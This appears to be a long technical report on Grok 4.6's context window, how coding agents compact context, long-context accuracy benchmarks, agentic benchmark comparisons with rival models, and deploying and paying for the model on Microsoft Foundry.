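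Providers can also split a long prompt across several processors, which exchange keys and values so that every token can still draw on all the earlier ones. This shortens the wait and spreads out the memory use, but it doesn't reduce the total work, and the exchange takes time. Splitting helps most during prefill, when, according to *Transformer Inference*, engineers can divide the work along any dimension. Decode handles one new token at a time, so there is no long input to divide.

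The largest contexts require several processors. Running Qwen3-235B at one million tokens takes about 1,000 GB of memory, according to *Add 1M support (#30)*, an update to Qwen's model card. The parameters take up roughly 470 GB of that, at 2 bytes each, and the cache takes up 193 GB. Temporary results take up much of the rest.

SpaceXAI has not disclosed which of these methods Grok 4.6 uses. A provider would have a strong reason to cap the window to save memory if the model were built like Qwen3-235B, but little reason if it were built like V4.1-Flash.

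### What agents do when the window fills

Most coding agents summarise the conversation before they reach the limit, which developers call compaction. Grok Build does this at 85 percent of the window, which is 170,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window and 425,000 in a 500,000-token one. GitHub says its Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, starts compacting at about 80 percent and keeps working while it does so. If the window reaches about 95 percent before the summary is ready, the agent pauses.

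Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, the files involved with important snippets, errors and their fixes, and open tasks. It drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning, so it may record that the agent changed a function without including the code. *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes how Claude Code reduces this loss by also carrying over the five files it opened most recently.

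Anthropic's simulation assumes a summary is 12 percent as long as the text it replaces. In the 200,000-token budget above, 107,270 tokens of work would shrink to about 12,900, leaving room for six more bug fixes before the next compaction. An agent with the larger window would complete 25 fixes before its first summary, so it would lose details less often.

SpaceXAI's service has a compaction function for developers who build their own agents. It replaces the whole earlier conversation with a single item that only SpaceXAI's service can interpret, so a conversation compacted there probably can't continue on Foundry. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* warns that compaction cannot fix a request that is already over the limit. If a developer sets the compaction threshold for a 500,000-token window and then moves the agent to a service that accepts only 200,000 tokens, the agent could therefore fail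 before it compacts the conversation.

A gentler method is to delete old tool results and keep the rest of the conversation word for word. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends this for agents that use many tools and no longer need the early results. If the agent needs a deleted result again, it has to repeat the call, and a test run or web page may have changed by then. Agno, which makes software for building agents, notes in its documentation that deleting text can also make part of the cache useless. The model computed the keys and values of later tokens with the deleted text in context, so the server has to reprocess everything after the deletion. It therefore makes sense to delete rarely and in large batches.

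Agents can also keep text out of the window until they need it. A coding agent can search for a function name and open only the matching files instead of loading the whole codebase. It can also save notes to a file and read them later. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* describes another approach, in which the agent writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result. Retrieval takes extra steps and works only if the agent searches for the right terms. A search for "timeout" will miss a file that uses the term "session expiry" instead.

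Some agents hand research to a subagent, a second agent with its own empty window. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files about session timeouts and returns a 420-token report. The main agent saves more than 90 percent of the space the files would have taken, but it has to rely on the subagent's judgement of what was important.

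## How accurately models use very long inputs

A cloud service checks that a request fits within the served window before running it, but it can't check whether the model took every page into account. An answer that misses a clause on page 400 costs about as much as a correct one and usually reads just as fluently. To measure how well a model uses long inputs, researchers have to test it on long inputs with known answers and count the mistakes.

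To turn the results into an effective context, they also have to decide how accurate is accurate enough. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, compared each model with itself. They measured its accuracy on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, called that the base score, and then lengthened the input:

effective context = longest tested input with accuracy ≥ 0.85 × base score

OpenAI's GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3 percent, so its threshold, 85 percent of that score, was 84.4 percent. It scored 89.2 percent at 8,000 tokens and 81.6 percent at 16,000, which gives an effective context of 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its stated window. The 85 percent cutoff is a convention. With a cutoff at 80 percent of the base score, the same results would give an effective context of 16,000 tokens, and with one at 95 percent, 4,000 tokens.

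The choice of task can matter even more. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on two tasks. When the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 75.4 percent on a question-answering task and from 30.6 to 4.0 percent on NoLiMa. Measured against its score at 4,000 tokens, its effective context is 32,000 tokens on the first task and 4,000 on the second.

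### Finding planted text

The best-known test is called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. The tester then repeats this with the sentence at different depths and with texts of different lengths. A good result shows that the model can retrieve information from every part of its window.

Finding a "needle", a sentence planted in a long text, shows little beyond a model's ability to retrieve that sentence. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is easier to spot because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that one sentence is very narrow evidence. The question also tends to repeat words from the needle. Attention compares queries with keys, so a repeated word is an easy match, and a model can pass without understanding much of the text.

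Two early studies gave less encouraging results. *Lost in the Middle*, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023, found that models did worse when the relevant passage was near the middle of the input than at either end. RULER, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, added more kinds of needles and multi-step tasks, such as following a value from one variable to the next. It also mixed the right document with others that might be relevant.

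Models now seem to have less trouble with information in the middle of a long input, at least for simple lookups. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with the fact to be found at 11 different positions, and found that position had no notable effect. Position did matter in another test, in which models had to copy a long run of one repeated word containing one different word. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning.

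MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a harder version of the needle test. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes many requests, several of them nearly identical, such as requests for a poem about rain. The model then has to reproduce a specific one of those poems, such as the fifth. All the poems about rain match the question equally well, so the model must also keep track of their order. Developers now most often quote the version with eight similar items.

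MRCR still gives the model an explicit description of what to find, and the correct answer is a copy of text in the input. A high score shows that the model can find the right item among similar ones, but not that it could compare the eight poems or notice that two of them contradict each other. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues make the same objection to retrieval tests generally in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*

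### Matching by meaning

NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the needle, which is the sentence hidden in the long input. One needle is a sentence about a character called Yuki who lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to link the question to that sentence by knowing that Kiasma is in Helsinki.

Most of the 12 models in the *NoLiMa* results did well on short inputs and badly on long ones. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them scored less than half their base score. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a stated window of two million tokens but an effective context of 2,000. Reasoning helped at moderate lengths, but on the ten hardest needle-question pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still fell from 99.9 percent to 31.1 percent at 32,000 tokens.

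Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as the use of long inputs. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why accuracy falls as the text gets longer. A model that answers correctly at 1,000 tokens evidently has the outside knowledge it needs, and still has it when the text is longer.

Chroma's own experiments avoid the problem by varying how closely the needle resembles the question. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured how similar each needle was in meaning to its question using embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It then lengthened the surrounding text while keeping the question and needle the same. On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster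 with those needles than with more similar ones.

Chroma also found that models were less accurate when the input contained distractors, sentences that look like the answer but aren't. For example, one question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. Five drafts of the same contract in one prompt would contain many distractors. Models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when they left the essays intact. Chroma has no explanation for this.

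Chroma sells a database for retrieving passages, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. But it published its code, and its main result agrees with NoLiMa's. The models it tested date from July 2025 or earlier.

### Whether length itself does harm

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't find the relevant text or because it finds the text but uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, placed the facts at the beginning and the question at the end, and put essays between them. In a separate run, they had the models recite the facts and the question word for word.

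When given 30,000-token inputs that included essays, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error. But its accuracy in answering those problems was 24.2 percent lower than without the essays.

To test whether the essays had distracted the model, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still dropped by 48 percent. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which left the distance between the facts and the question as the only difference. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 percent on the sums and from 57.3 to 7.3 percent on the programming problems.

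Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent when the researchers moved the facts next to the question and put the blank space in front of both, so distance isn't the whole cause either. They connect the problem to a bias in how models learn to handle positions during training. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* offers some support for this. Its method, which adjusts how a model encodes token positions, raised another small Qwen model's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2 to 29.1 percent.

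The effect was much weaker in larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right, and neither lost more than 7 points on any other task. Gemini improved at arithmetic word problems. Du and colleagues report a drop of 67.6 points for a Claude model on general knowledge, but that number is hard to trust because, in the same table, Claude's results for the sums and for programming are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. So the best evidence that length alone reduces accuracy comes from Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters, and it may not apply to a model of Grok's size.

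### Reasoning across whole documents

Real work with long documents often requires combining information from several places rather than finding a single fact. A reader may need figures from three annual reports, or the reason a character changes her mind over 300 pages. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues criticize researchers for grouping tasks as "long context" merely because the inputs are long, although the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

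*One Thousand and One Pairs* introduced a test called NoCha. People who had read a novel wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. These claims can depend on events throughout the book. The drawback is that a model may have seen the book, or discussions of it, during training.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs independent tests of AI models, built its long-context reasoning test, AA-LCR, around office documents. The test has 100 questions, 63 of them about company documents, and uses 30 sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens each. Each answer requires information from several documents and at least one inference. Human testers got 40 to 60 percent right on the first attempt, although each question was solved by at least one tester. The test resembles office work far more than tests that ask a model to find a planted sentence, but a low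 score may have little to do with length because the questions also require calculation and general reasoning.

A medical counterpart, MLCR-AA, uses shorter inputs and stricter marking. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes ten invented patient files of about 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each containing 50 to 150 summaries. Artificial Analysis runs 60 unpublished questions on these files, three times each. In one question of this type, the model must infer from a series of four neurosurgical consultations why surgery became a less likely option. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the file.

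Other language models grade this test and don't always agree, so its scores are best treated as approximate. After Wisedocs rewrote the instructions, two of the judges agreed on accuracy in 62.3 percent of a calibration sample, up from 12.9 percent.

Noticing what is missing is a separate skill, needed for tasks such as checking whether a contract lacks a standard clause. In *AbsenceBench*, Willison reproduces results from a test in which models receive a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify what is gone. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the models he lists, with an average of 71.2 percent, while GPT-4.1 scored 49.3 percent. None of the listed models scored above 40 percent when the text was a set of proposed code changes. Models probably find the task hard because attention works by matching tokens that are present, and a deleted line leaves no key to match.

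### How far newer models have closed the gap

Many of the worst results above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the best models have improved a lot since then. The clearest evidence comes from MRCR with eight similar items. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models with million-token windows and found scores from 24.5 to 76 percent. The website CodingFleet later added two more. The highest scores appear in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch post for that model.

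| Model | MRCR score, eight items, near one million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The OpenAI scores are for inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens. OpenAI reports 91.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, the range that includes Grok's stated window. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

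For lookups, he is probably right about that one model. But progress has been uneven: Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor, and OpenAI's score barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then jumped. So a newer model or a larger window doesn't guarantee better accuracy. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any reasoning effort, so a customer on a cheaper setting may get less accurate results.

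Scores for reasoning across documents have risen too. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-LCR in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 69 percent. In November 2026, the open model Kimi K3 led the revised test, *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7 percent. The revision may explain some of the gain of almost 20 points, but probably not all of it.

In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which uses medical files, with a pass rate of only 43.9 percent. Models rarely got facts wrong, and the best scored 98.9 percent on accuracy, but they left things out, and none scored above 64.8 percent on completeness. The files would fit into Foundry's 200,000-token window three times over, so a bigger window would not raise the score.

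Small models are far less accurate on long inputs than the best models. In results published in November 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 4 percent on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, which is lower than most of the 2024 models scored. A company that uses a small model to save money may not benefit from the progress of the best models.

### Whole documents or selected passages

A developer with 400,000 tokens of documents can put everything in the prompt, if the service accepts it, or run a search first and give the model only the passages that look relevant. The second method, called retrieval-augmented generation, uses far less computation and was also more accurate in several recent experiments.

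Chroma tested models on 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each question came with either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with only the relevant parts, and reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Given the full history, which included both dates, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the dates were missing.

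Chroma's focused prompts started from passages that people had labeled as relevant, so the result is an upper limit on what retrieval can achieve. A real search misses some of these passages and returns others that don't help.

*UNREAL* (2026) comes closer to real conditions. On LOFT, a benchmark for comparing long prompts with retrieval, a model that read a selection of passages beat the same model reading everything, whatever the size of the selection. In a second experiment, the researchers always included the passage with the answer and added either random passages or ones that a search had ranked as relevant. The relevant-looking passages lowered accuracy more, and the difference grew with the number of passages added. Retrieving fifty passages as a precaution can therefore make answers less accurate.

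Retrieval fails completely when the search misses the right passage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports this finding. It adapts NoLiMa to inputs of 10,000 to one million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens at the upper end) and requires the model to cite the planted sentence as well as answer the question. NoLiMa is hard for search because the question and the planted sentence share so few words. Some versions also plant a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge, which shows whether a model relies on the text or on what it learned in training.

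One compromise is to have the model itself, rather than a search engine, pick out the relevant parts of a long input. Du and colleagues had the model copy out those parts, then gave it only the copy and the question in a fresh prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised a Mistral model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o, which was already good, gained at most 4 points on RULER's questions. The model still has to read the full input once, so the input must still fit in the context window.

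Retrieval works better when a few passages contain the answer and the question suggests what to search for, as with the notice period in a supplier contract. It is better to give the model the whole text when the answer depends on how the text's many parts relate, when something may be missing, or when nobody can predict the wording of the relevant passage. Search is poorly suited to checking whether any of 60 contracts lacks a liability cap, because it looks for text that exists. Putting all the contracts in one huge prompt may also work poorly, given the AbsenceBench results. Checking them one by one would be slower but safer.

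OpenAI still uses retrieval, even with a model that scores 96 percent near a million tokens. Its coding agent, Codex, can keep notes and search earlier context windows after they fill up, which lets GPT-6 Astra recover details missing from its notes, such as a test result.

### Grok's scores

The most useful result for Grok 4.6 is its score of 81.0 percent on AA-LCR v1.1 at xhigh reasoning effort, from Artificial Analysis' page on the model. The score is respectable, though 7.7 points behind Kimi K3's. If the revised test still has 100 questions, the choice of questions could easily move a score by about four points, so the gap suggests a real difference but is not large. The older Grok 4 scored 68 percent on the original version, placing second in August 2025.

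Grok did much worse on the medical files. It passed 17.2 percent of the time, or on 31 of 180 answers, compared with 79 for Claude Fable 5.2. Most models lose marks on that test by leaving things out, so Grok's answers were probably incomplete more often than wrong, though the overall score doesn't show whether this is so.

Both tests use inputs of about 100,000 tokens or less, a fifth of the stated window and half of what Microsoft lists for Foundry. Neither SpaceXAI's model card nor its launch post shows how accurate Grok 4.6 is when the advertised 500,000-token window is full. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers about 40 evaluations, but none is a dedicated long-context test. It includes long agentic tasks such as SWE-Marathon, which can take millions of tokens, but an agent spreads those over many requests and may summarise along the way. The launch post's table of ten benchmarks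 has no long-context test either.

A customer can get a rough answer by testing the model on their own documents, using about 50 questions with known answers. They should ask each question first with only the relevant pages in the prompt, then with enough surrounding material to reach 50,000, 100,000 and 190,000 tokens, keeping the reasoning effort the same. Applying the 85 percent rule, with the score from the relevant pages alone as the base score, gives an effective context for that kind of work. With 50 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 85 percent could score from about 75 to 95, so only a large drop is meaningful. The questions should resemble the real job, because a model that can find an invoice number at 190,000 tokens may still fail to identify two invoices that cover the same delivery.

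## How Grok 4.6 performs on long tasks

Grok 4.6 was near the top of the leading models of August 2026 on long office projects, but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on long software jobs. Microsoft's announcement cites Terminal-Bench 3.0, 3DCodeBench and AA-Briefcase as evidence for the model, but omits SWE-Marathon, which has longer tasks than any of them. The scores below come from SpaceXAI's model card, with Grok at high reasoning effort and its rivals at their maximum settings.

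| Benchmark | Who ran the test | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harbor | 26.0% | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| 3DCodeBench | no outside tester named | 54.0% | 49.9% | not listed |
| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | 1577 Elo | 1715 Elo | 1502 Elo |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 | Abundant AI | 31.9% | 50.0% | 42.5% |

Outside organisations ran two of the three tests, so those two results are more trustworthy than a reader would assume from Microsoft's footnotes, which credit the model provider in the copy from Argon Systems.

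### Work in a computer terminal

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, which range from repairing databases to designing chips and writing formal proofs. The agent types commands inside a container, an isolated software environment. It is given its time limit and may use the internet, but is instructed not to look for solutions there. At the end, Terminal-Bench copies the agent's files to a second container and checks them there, so the agent can't tamper with the tests.

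Every such test also needs a harness, the software that passes the task to the model, carries out its tool calls and controls what stays in the context window. Grok 4.6 ran in SpaceXAI's Grok Build. It solved 26.0 percent of the tasks, well above Grok 4.5's 15.7 percent but far below Opus 5's score.

Grok 4.6 does better on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 88.4 percent, level with the leading models. But the benchmark's makers replaced that version because the top scores had bunched together. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0.

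Version 4.0 followed in late August. According to Terminal-Bench, it drops eight tasks, fixes 19 others and gives agents eight hours for every task. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Grok 4.6 scores 20.3 percent and Opus 5 scores 53.9, so the gap nearly doubled. Every leading model always solved two of the dropped tasks, and their removal probably explains about two points of Grok's decline. The longer time limit may have helped Opus 5 more than Grok.

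### 3D models written as code

*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing Python scripts that build objects in Blender, a 3D modelling program, from a description or reference pictures. It covers 212 kinds of object, including crabs, dragonflies, furniture and kitchenware. If running the script in Blender produces a valid object, software compares the object's shape, and its appearance from four angles, with those of a reference object.

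This is the only one of Microsoft's three benchmarks on which Grok beats Opus 5, and it is also the least documented. Gao and colleagues report several separate measures, whereas SpaceXAI gives a single "reward" without explaining how it combined them. SpaceXAI also doesn't specify which harness the rival models used.

3DCodeBench is also weak evidence about long tasks. The reference scripts average 531 lines and 20.5 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. Even if an agent needs several rounds of corrections, the work should fit easily into any current context window. Most failures came from scripts that called Blender's functions incorrectly, and many objects that did render had floating or disconnected parts. A good score therefore mostly reflects knowledge of Blender and a grasp of geometry.

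Microsoft cites the result as a sign of Grok's potential in manufacturing and product design. Other tests in the model card support that claim better, because they involve mechanical parts and outside companies ran them. On CADGenBench, which Mecado ran, Grok scored 40.9 percent, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.1 and Opus 5 at 36.6. On Normal Factory's PartBench, it scored 58.5 percent at xhigh effort, close to Fable 5's 59.9 and above Opus 5's 52.4. On gNucleus's CADBench, it scored 88.4 percent, slightly behind Opus 5's 90.6.

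### Office projects

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks drawn from four fictional projects, each set over several weeks, in fields such as data science and banking operations. The agent must find what it needs among thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, and then produce a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. Although the projects span weeks, a model starts every task afresh, without its own earlier submissions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

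Artificial Analysis runs all models in its own harness. Graders check each deliverable against a list of yes-or-no criteria, then compare it with another model's version for quality of analysis and presentation. The results feed into an Elo rating, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of comparisons:

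expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Opus 5 is 138 points ahead of Grok 4.6, so it should win about 69 percent of the time. Grok's three-point lead over Fable 5 is effectively a tie.

Even a highly rated model can produce work that isn't ready to use. Fable 5 led the benchmark when it launched in June but met every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Grok's rating is level with Fable 5's, so most of its deliverables probably also contained at least one fault.

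### Work that outgrows the window

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 projects estimated to take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to write a C compiler in the Rust programming language, and another is to build a working copy of the chat service Slack. Agents get two to ten hours. Hidden tests then check the result. For the compiler, they make 896 comparisons with an established compiler.

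The 1,300 runs in the original study used an average of 27.2 million tokens each, enough to fill a 500,000-token window 54 times. Most of those tokens were resent history, so the models' output is a better guide to how much context a run needs. The models produced 192.7 million tokens in total, or about 148,000 per run, which would fill most of a 200,000-token window even without any input. Agents therefore have to compact their history on the longer runs.

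How well they do this depends on the harness and the model's planning as well as the window. Terminus 2, an open-source harness, had to summarise in 71 runs and succeeded in none of them, compared with 8.9 percent of its other runs. Harder tasks also take longer and would fail more often anyway, so this difference is weak evidence for larger windows. When Desai and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3 percent of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3 percent of the time.

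A larger context window would not fix the most common problems. In a sample of 526 failures, 73 percent came from code that didn't work or from running out of time, and nearly all showed signs of inadequate testing. Agents also got stuck, and in Claude Code the success rate fell from 41.9 to 3.2 percent as the longest streak of identical tool calls grew.

For version 1.1, Abundant AI ran Grok in Grok Build and each rival in its own developer's harness. Grok 4.6 scored only 2.5 points higher than Grok 4.5, which is weak evidence of improvement because the benchmark has so few tasks and its results vary so much between runs. Terminal-Bench better supports SpaceXAI's claim that the new model improved at long-running work.

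On shorter jobs, Grok performs about as well as Opus 5. Vals AI tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Grok solved 96 percent of the problems that take 15 minutes to an hour, and Opus 5 solved 97 percent. On the 42 problems that take one to four hours, Grok solved 93 percent and Opus 5 solved 90 percent, a difference of one problem. However, both models scored so close to 100 percent that the test could hardly show a gap between them.

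### The rival missing from the launch table

In its launch post, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on ten benchmarks. Grok led three of them. The table left out Opus 5, which Anthropic had released 19 days earlier and which SpaceXAI did include in the model card. Adding it changes the leader on seven of the ten:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Best rival in the launch table | Claude Opus 5 |
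|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | Fable 5, 62 | 63 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional documents) | 1753 Elo | Fable 5, 1741 Elo | 1849 Elo |
| AA-Briefcase | 1577 Elo | Fable 5, 1574 Elo | 1715 Elo |
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting, law) | 57.5% | Fable 5, 59.2% | 60.6% |
| APEX-SWE (integration and fault-finding) | 56.4% | Fable 5, 58.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 65.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73% | 74.0% |
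| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 34.6% | 43.5% |

With Opus 5 included, Grok keeps a clear lead only on Harvey's legal benchmark, where it scored 15.8 percent to Opus 5's 11.7 percent in a test by Vals AI. SpaceXAI doesn't explain why it left Opus 5 out.

The launch table shaped some early coverage. SiliconANGLE reported that Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 on three benchmarks and did not mention Opus 5. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Grok as "essentially even" with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. That is correct, but the composite score doesn't show Grok's weakness on long terminal work. Early readers may also have lacked the fuller comparison in the model card. The card bears the launch date, but Forkast reported that the model shipped without one.

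### Effort and harness

SpaceXAI mostly tested Grok at high effort, one step below its top setting, xhigh, while rival models ran at their maximum. The extra effort usually seems to make little difference, as moving from high to xhigh raised Grok's score by 0.6 points on CADBench, 0.9 on CursorBench and 1.1 on DeepSWE. The gain was larger on EEBench, a test of circuit design, where the score rose from 53.0 to 60.0 percent, just below Opus 5's 61.6.

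A higher effort setting would probably not close the gap in terminal work. When Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 at xhigh effort, Grok scored 17.2 percent, slightly less than its 20.3 percent at high effort on the public leaderboard.

The harness is harder to discount because it can change how a model works. In the SWE-Marathon study, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. A developer's harness presumably suits its own model best, so it is reasonable to test each model in its developer's harness, but the scores then measure the model and harness together. Opus 5 still leads on AA-Briefcase, where all models use the same harness, and it leads by 7.3 points on APEX-SWE, which Mercor ran with Terminus 2.

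Foundry customers who build their own agents should be especially careful with the Grok Build scores, since their own software may summarise, retry and test differently.

### How many tokens Grok uses

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 needs fewer steps and fewer output tokens than other leading models. It gives an exact figure only for CursorBench, a test of editing tasks in the Cursor code editor, where Grok averaged 41,136 output tokens per task at xhigh effort and scored 70.8 percent. The test favours Grok somewhat, because SpaceX owns Cursor, which ran the evaluation, and SpaceXAI trained the model on data from Cursor users.

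Independent figures from AA-Briefcase support the claim for office work. Artificial Analysis counted about 53 turns per task and 0.5 billion input tokens for Grok, against 103 turns and 2 billion tokens for Opus 5. The token counts must be totals for all 91 tasks, because 53 requests that each filled a 500,000-token window would come to only 26.5 million. Dividing by tasks and turns gives the average size of a request:

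- Grok 4.6: 0.5 billion ÷ 91 ÷ 53 ≈ 104,000 tokens
- Claude Opus 5: 2 billion ÷ 91 ÷ 103 ≈ 213,000 tokens

Grok's average request would fit within the 200,000-token limit that Microsoft lists for Foundry. But if the agent's history grows steadily, the last requests of a typical task would be about twice the average size, which would put them at the limit, and longer tasks would need compaction.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok used more tokens and cost more per solved task than Opus 5, although its full run used fewer tokens and cost less. Snorkel AI lists 4.0 billion tokens and $3,600 for Grok's full run, and 6.9 billion tokens and $6,100 for Opus 5's. Opus 5 solved 2.7 times as many tasks, so Grok used about 1.5 times as many tokens per solved task and cost about 1.6 times as much.

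### Standing in late 2026

Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in August. By December its score was 31, well below the median of 44 for models in its price class. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests with harder ones, not because the model got worse. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* describes the August version, which included older tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The new version includes Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, of which Grok solved about two (2.9 percent).

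Newer models now score far higher than Grok 4.6 on long tasks. Grok 4.6 has 1538 Elo on the revised AA-Briefcase, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811 and Opus 5 has fallen to 15th with 1653. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok 4.6 ranks 16th of 23. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 58.2 percent at a sixth of the cost of Grok 4.6's run. Grok 4.7 scores 37.6 percent at xhigh effort.

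Grok 4.6 has held up better in some kinds of business work. It still leads Snorkel AI's test of financial workflows with 25.1 percent, ahead of Grok 4.7 at 20.2 percent, and is second on Snorkel's legal test with 40.7 percent, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 46.0 percent. A bank might reasonably keep Grok 4.6 on its shortlist for financial work, but it would have to plan for frequent failures, since the model failed about three in four of the financial tasks in the test.

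## Deploying Grok 4.6 on Foundry and paying for it

Trying Grok 4.6 on Foundry is cheap and takes a few short steps, because Microsoft runs the servers and charges by the token. Relying on it for daily business is riskier, because the preview comes without service guarantees and the deployment type Microsoft has announced a price for lets Microsoft process prompts in any Azure region. The bill depends mainly on how much text an agent resends and how much of that text the service reads from its cache.

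### From the catalog to a working endpoint

An endpoint is the web address where a customer's programs send requests. To get one, the customer needs an Azure subscription and permission to deploy models, which the standard Contributor role typically includes. xAI's guide from June describes the steps using Grok 4.3 in its examples, but the procedure for Grok 4.6 is probably the same.

1. Compare Grok 4.6 with other models in the catalog and read its model card.
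2. Create a resource and a project in the Foundry portal, or select existing ones.
3. Select the model, click "Deploy" and name the deployment. The customer can't change this name later.
4. Choose between paying by the token and reserving capacity.
5. Wait until the portal shows the deployment as ready, then try some prompts in the Playground, a test page in the portal.

Both companies advise customers to evaluate the model on their own work before deploying it. Customers usually need a trial deployment to run the evaluation, and one billed by the token costs nothing while idle. Microsoft's instant access feature, which is in preview, lets customers call some models by name without a deployment, but it is unclear whether Grok 4.6 is one of them.

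The test suggested earlier, with 50 questions at each of three lengths (50,000, 100,000 and 190,000 tokens), would use 17 million input tokens, which would cost $34 at the announced price. Developers who run evaluations through Foundry's software kit should check their code first. Microsoft changed evaluation jobs over the summer to run in the background, so a program that reads the result immediately after starting a job will no longer work.

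Next, the customer's program has to prove that it is allowed to use the deployment. xAI recommends Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, over a fixed API key. An administrator gives the program's identity a role called Cognitive Services OpenAI User. The program then obtains a short-lived access token (unrelated to the tokens that measure text), so there is no permanent password to leak.

Access tokens usually expire after about an hour. Microsoft's Python sample for the Responses API fetches a token once and keeps using it, while xAI's sample gives the client library a function that can fetch a new one. xAI's approach is therefore the better choice for agents that run longer than an hour.

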